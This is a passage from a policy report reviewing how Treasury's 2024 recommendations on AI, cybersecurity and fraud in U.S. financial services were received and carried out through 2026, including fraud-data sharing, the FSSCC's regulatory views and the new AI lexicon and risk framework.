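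In testimony, Benda argued that section 314(b) was not designed for automated exchange between industries, and asked Congress for a separate law on sharing fraud information, with an explicit safe harbour that would also cover phone companies and online platforms. Benda also raised practical problems that a safe harbour would not solve, including the need for common data standards and for a decision on who would build, run and pay for a network.

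### What became of the proposed remedies

Treasury's most specific hope was the ABA's planned information exchange, which aimed to close the data gap for smaller institutions. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that the association was developing it with about 20 banks and eventually wanted to open it to every institution that section 314(b) covers. American Banker's *ABA to launch information sharing exchange to help banks fight fraud* put the first test in early 2024. By that spring, the ABA hoped to start a pilot in the autumn, according to Fintech Nexus.

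The exchange appears not to have launched. In July 2026 Benda told the Senate committee that the ABA and the industry were still working to "develop mechanisms for sharing fraud indicators", and he did not mention the exchange. Its only known participants are the roughly 20 banks that signed up to test it.

The plan was for a bank to alert others to a suspected fraudster's account quickly enough for them to stop payments to it. That could help in a case like Arup's, where the money left in a series of transfers. It would do less for the fraud data divide, because a small bank would need a large set of labelled examples to train a model, and alerts about individual accounts don't provide that.

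The ABA has had more success with its simpler Fraud Contact Directory, which helps banks reach one another about fraud. The directory is in use and has opened to international banks, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), but it supplies contacts rather than data.

Treasury also cited the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large, regional and foreign banks, for BITS, a forum where executives work together on policy, cybersecurity and fraud. BITS may help the institute's members coordinate, but it does not supply data to community banks.

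Treasury's boldest idea was a "data lake" that would include the government's own historical fraud reports and be available for training AI. Treasury had reason to think government data could be useful, since one of its bureaus had recovered more than $375 million in the 2023 fiscal year with a fraud-detection process that used AI. But nobody seems to have built the data lake, and Benda said in July 2026 that the infrastructure for exchanging fraud signals in real time was still missing. Meanwhile, Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* describes a growing number of smaller platforms for sharing information about scams.

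### What small institutions received and what firms asked for in 2026

Small institutions did get free cybersecurity help through Project Fortress, a Treasury programme. A second article in Community Banking Connections (2025) highlights two of its services for community banks: an automated feed of cyberthreat information and Cyber Hygiene, a scanning programme run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. The feed combines signals from Treasury, other agencies, international partners, participating institutions and more than 40 public sources, according to National Mortgage News' *Treasury, banking groups band together to fight cyberattacks*. Benda said in that article that the barrier to entry was "very low" and that banks could use the tools with their existing staff.

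Both services help small institutions that are short of money and staff, but neither supplies the fraud records they lack. Project Fortress therefore mainly strengthened the kind of sharing that already worked. The scanning also depends on CISA, which now has far fewer staff.

Treasury heard many of the 2024 complaints again at two roundtables in April 2026. U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports that participants on 7 April described problems with the cost of data and with getting and sharing it, particularly for smaller firms. Some suggested that regulators set up a sandbox, a controlled setting where a cross-section of the industry could share data and test AI tools under simulated conditions. On 27 April, Treasury reported, participants sought more legal protection for sharing personal information to fight fraud, and asked regulators to help firms share more about cheque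 fraud. They also wanted more feedback on the suspicious activity reports they file, to improve their AI models.

FinCEN's guidance, issued six weeks later, partly met the request for legal protection. Somebody would have to build and fund the shared data and sandbox that firms also requested. Treasury's summaries do not attribute the requests to particular firms, so it is unclear from them how far community banks' priorities differed from those of large banks. Small institutions did have some input on legal protection, as America's Credit Unions said that the new guidance reflected several of its recommendations.

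Several firms at the second April meeting also complained that vendors may adopt AI tools without telling the institutions that use their products. Treasury had advised banks in 2024 to ask vendors for such notice. The problem is likely to be worst for small banks, which rely on vendors for all their AI and have little bargaining power with them.

Federal help with AI security can carry legal risks too. The Trump administration's new cybersecurity hub for banks, Gold Eagle, collects information about vulnerabilities. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports its vulnerabilities there could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

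## How the industry received the report and what became of its ten next steps

The financial industry welcomed the March 2024 report, but much of the published reaction came from organisations that had helped produce it. Criticism is hard to find. Consumer groups, which Treasury had not interviewed, seem to have published no response, and there is little public record of how community bankers responded. The industry's welcome shows that it was comfortable with the report but is poor evidence that the findings were right.

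### Bankers, lawyers, vendors and the press

The ABA was the industry group most closely involved in the report. In *Treasury: AI-fueled cyber threats bring new challenges*, John Carlson (2024), an ABA senior vice president, disclosed that ABA staff were among the interviewees and that the association had organised the meetings behind the annexed FSSCC paper. He summarised the report without criticising it, quoted its passages on the ABA's planned fraud-data exchange, and suggested that Treasury could pursue the next steps through a partnership like the one it had set up for cloud computing.

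Carlson's summary changed one of those steps. Treasury had written that regulation "remains an open question" and promised only to map the rules and explore better coordination between regulators. Carlson listed this as "Clarify how AI will be regulated in the future", which is closer to what banks wanted.

Treasury promised to help create a common AI lexicon and expand NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but the law firm Mintz, in *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud* (2024), described both as recommendations to industry and regulators. The distinction matters because it is easier to hold a department to its own promises than to advice it gave others.

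In April 2024, Debevoise advised financial institutions to prepare for further regulation by adopting the report's best practices. The advice was reasonable at the time, although the federal AI tools that followed were voluntary.

Other readers disagreed about how ready banks were. Protecht's *U.S. Treasury on AI risk management*, by a vendor of risk-management software, called the report "a good set of recommendations" and told firms that they probably already had the capabilities to meet them. National Mortgage News' *Treasury report examines gaps in banks' AI risk management* emphasised the divide between large and small banks and the inadequacies in how institutions managed AI risk. Both views had some basis in the report, because the people Treasury interviewed were also divided.

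### The FSSCC's case for a "more dynamic" approach

The strongest views on regulation are the FSSCC's, in the annex. Its committee wrote that uncertainty about regulation can slow the use of new technology even when effective controls are in place. It called for "a more dynamic regulatory approach", in which regulators would set clear outcomes and oversee a firm's overall risk management but let the firm choose its methods. Firms could then quickly deploy any tool that met strict risk criteria, without "overly restrictive oversight".

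The U.S. Treasury took no such position, but it reported that some firms feared fragmentation if state, federal and foreign regulators each wrote their own rules for AI.

A good argument for the committee's approach is that regulators cannot vet every model and detailed rules on AI would soon be out of date. But in the same paper, the committee described large language models as "notably opaque" and hard to audit, and worried that human reviewers might trust their outputs too readily. This is evidence against relying on a bank's risk management, because the bank would have to measure its own risks in the systems where they are hardest to measure.

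The committee wrote the paper to inform policymakers, and some of its recommendations were for regulators. Because Treasury printed the paper inside its own report, readers could easily mistake the committee's recommendations for government policy. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking sector, regulators announce joint effort to address AI risks* (2024) made the distinction less clear by saying that the FSSCC had released "a list of recommendations for the industry" as part of Treasury's report.

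### The April 2024 briefing

On 18 April 2024, Treasury and industry representatives met at the ABA's headquarters in Washington to announce how they would follow up on the report. They planned monthly meetings on subjects such as how the sector could use AI and how to close the capability gap between large and small institutions.

Todd Conklin, Treasury's chief AI officer, named the capability gap, the fraud data divide and the expansion of the NIST framework among the ten next steps. He said government and industry had previously identified challenges together but "did not materially address these challenges together in a regulatory manner", and that this was "no longer the case". It is unclear what he meant by "regulatory", because the Treasury office that led the report doesn't write rules for banks.

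Deborah Guild, the FSSCC's chair and head of enterprise technology and security at PNC, warned that banks' defensive AI could itself have vulnerabilities. Rob Nichols, the ABA's chief executive, was more optimistic, saying that banks had used AI for longer than most industries and that their investments could help them defend themselves.

The monthly meetings appear to have produced no published work in 2024. That December, Treasury still described an AI cybersecurity forum as a recommendation of the March report, which suggests that no formal body existed yet.

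### The December 2024 report and the revocation

Treasury's request for information, open from 12 June to 12 August 2024, covered AI in financial services generally, including lending, insurance and investment advice. The results appeared in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024), whose lead authors, Jensen and Laxton, were Treasury policy advisers.

Many respondents supported considering broader consumer protections, clearer data standards, and consistent federal standards that would reduce conflicts between state laws. But every participant interviewed for the March report had said that existing rules allowed prudent innovation. Part of the difference is that the letters covered a wider subject, including lending, where AI can harm customers more directly than in cybersecurity. The letters also suggest that the earlier unanimity was partly due to Treasury's choice of interviewees.

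The letters and Treasury's research supported one of the industry's March complaints. Respondents broadly agreed that conflicting state laws could create uneven requirements, and Treasury counted at least 191 AI-related bills that legislators in 31 states introduced in 2023, only 14 of which became law.

Jensen and Laxton took up several of the March proposals. They recommended more work on nutrition labels, further cooperation with NIST and help for smaller firms in developing and using AI. They also backed legislation to give regulators adequate powers to examine financial firms' vendors, because those powers vary between regulators. This could matter a great deal to small institutions that get all their AI from vendors. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that regulators oversaw AI through existing frameworks but that the credit union regulator's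 key oversight tools were limited.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 a month later. This did not formally cancel the ten next steps, because they were Treasury's own commitments, but the department's new leaders had little reason to carry them out.

### The six resources of 2026

On 18 February 2026, Treasury announced that the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between the FSSCC and the regulators' committee, the FBIIC, had finished its work on the same subjects. Treasury said it would release six resources by the end of the month.

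The first two came out the next day. The AI Lexicon defines common AI terms, which addresses the 2024 complaint that firms could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the lexicon is optional and regulators will not use it to interpret rules or contracts.

The second, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, adapts NIST's general guidance for financial firms. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, co-wrote it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains how the framework works. KPMG, a consultancy, contributed to the framework and sells help with using it.

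A bank first completes a questionnaire on matters such as its use of vendors' AI, the sensitivity of its data and the effect of AI on its business. The answers place it in one of four stages of adoption: initial, minimal, evolving or embedded. The stage determines how many of the framework's 230 control objectives apply, from 21 at the initial stage to all of them at the embedded stage. A control objective is a policy, process or other step that reduces an AI risk, such as tracking the laws that apply to AI and building them into the bank's procedures. For each objective, a reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence that a control is working.

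The stages are meant to spare small institutions unnecessary work, but the benefit may be smaller than the figure of 21 suggests. According to KPMG's summary, a bank at the minimal stage does not use AI to handle sensitive data. A community bank that buys a fraud-detection model to score its customers' payments would therefore seem to be at the evolving stage, even if it has no AI staff. It would have more objectives to meet than a bank that uses AI only for minor internal tasks.

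The other four resources arrived about a month late. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reported their release on 26 March.

- **Identity and authentication.** This resource consists of two papers. The first sets out ten tactics that attackers use, grouped under deepfake impersonation, synthetic identities and AI agents, along with defences and a scale for judging how mature a firm's controls are. According to Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance*, the second proposes 20 actions for policymakers. It asks governments to update identity-checking rules so that banks feel comfortable using passkeys and mobile driving licences.
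- **Explainability.** This paper concentrates on generative AI and suggests steps for making its outputs more trustworthy and transparent.
- **Data nutrition labelling.** An FSSCC group and PNC propose a structured way to evaluate the quality of data used in AI. A companion video shows how to apply it.
- **AI-enhanced fraud.** This paper covers how criminals use AI, what to teach staff and customers, and how to respond to incidents, including deepfakes.

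The nutrition label has changed since 2024. Firms had told Treasury they wanted vendors of generative AI to disclose what data they had trained a model on, where it came from and what would happen to any data a bank submitted. The 2026 method is for assessing data quality, which is useful to a bank preparing its own data. But a bank cannot assess a vendor's training data unless the vendor discloses enough about it.

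Treasury stressed that the resources offered practical help "rather than prescriptive requirements", but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) called the first two "soft law" likely to become a reference in examinations and contract negotiations. The advisory firm Grant Thornton said that the six resources signalled a shift in what regulators expect. It also reported that 18% of the banking leaders it surveyed were fully confident of passing an independent review of their AI controls within 90 days.

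ZwillGen's forecast is more plausible, because an examiner looking for a way to judge a bank's AI controls could easily turn to a detailed framework that regulators helped develop. But using it would be the examiner's choice, and the framework creates no legal duty.

### What happened to each step

| Next step | What Treasury promised in March 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common AI lexicon | Develop one with regulators and the FSSCC | Completed in February 2026 |
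| Capability gap | Bring core providers, FSSCC members, regulators and consumer advocates together, and explore wider access to AI | Small institutions have free cybersecurity services and a framework with stages, but Treasury appears to have published nothing from talks with core providers |
| Fraud data divide | Improve the sharing of Treasury's fraud data and convene an internal anti-fraud team | Banks have clearer legal cover for sharing, but no common pool of data for training AI |
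| Regulation | Map current and expected rules, and explore better coordination | The oversight group brought regulators together, and the new framework draws on existing rules, but Treasury appears to have published no full map |
| NIST framework | Help NIST's AI Safety Institute set up a working group to adapt it for finance | Completed by another route, with the Cyber Risk Institute as co-author |
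| Data supply chains and nutrition labels | Decide with industry, NIST and two other agencies whether to explore them further | The FSSCC and PNC have published a labelling method centred on data quality |
| Explainability | Study it further with industry and NIST | The FSSCC has published recommended practices, but generative AI remains hard to explain |
| Gaps in human capital | No commitment, only advice to firms on training | None of the six resources is mainly about skills, though the fraud paper covers awareness training |
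| Digital identity | Monitor developments and support work on standards | The FSSCC has published two papers, and Treasury has promised guidance on digital credentials |
| International coordination | Continue working with foreign governments and the FSB | The FSB delivered its promised assessment and has since consulted on sound practices |

The steps that called for a document made the most progress. The lexicon and the adapted NIST framework exist, and there are papers on labels, explainability and identity. There has been less progress on the capability gap and the fraud data divide, which needed somebody to provide data, money or staff. Treasury did make progress with its own data. Jensen and Laxton report that by October 2024 it had announced $1 billion in recovered fraud and improper payments from using machine learning on Treasury cheque fraud. But that system protects federal payments,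 and a community bank cannot use it to train a model.

Work on digital identity has gone further than Treasury's modest promise implied, partly for reasons unrelated to the 2024 report. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), required Treasury to make recommendations on verifying identity. In the resulting report to Congress, Treasury pledged guidance on how banks can use verifiable digital credentials in their existing customer checks, according to Biometric Update.

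International coordination was the only step with a deadline. The FSB was due to update its assessment of AI's risks to financial stability by the end of 2024, and published the update on 14 November. In 2026 it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, including examples of explainability and performance testing. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks in its *Response to Consultation*. It called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", but had reservations. The March 2024 report seems never to have received this kind of outside scrutiny.

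### How far the 2026 work continues the 2024 agenda

Five of the six resources closely match a next step from the 2024 report, and the sixth, the fraud paper, overlaps with another next step. The same two bodies made up the partnership, and Guild still chaired the FSSCC in February 2026. The ABA, PNC and NIST took part in the 2024 interviews and also contributed to the new work.

U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, however, presents the resources as support for President Trump's AI Action Plan and does not mention the 2024 report. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) also says that the oversight group came out of the plan, which the White House published in July 2025.

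Little documentary evidence links the two efforts. KPMG, a contributor to the new framework, explains why the industry needed it by citing Treasury's December 2024 report, which built on the March one. This shows that KPMG saw the earlier work as relevant, but not that Treasury was carrying out the March report's next steps.

More likely, both efforts drew on the same requests from industry. The FSSCC had already reported in its paper that agreement was growing on the need to link AI frameworks, possibly through a financial version of NIST's. The firms that Treasury interviewed had asked for the lexicon and the labels. They still wanted both after the change of president, and could pursue them under a new name.

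In 2024 Treasury neither endorsed nor discouraged the use of AI, but its purpose had changed by 2026. In *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, its chief AI officer, Paras Malik, said the lexicon and framework would "help institutions move faster with AI". Nextgov described the initiative as part of a wider effort to reduce regulatory friction. On regulation, the 2026 work is closer to the FSSCC's annex than to Treasury's 2024 position.

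Consumer protection has fared worst. Jensen and Laxton had suggested that regulators clarify how to assess AI models for discriminatory effects. In November 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had removed disparate impact as a prohibited practice under its fair-lending rule, and was asking a court to dismiss a lawsuit by consumer groups and others to stop the change.
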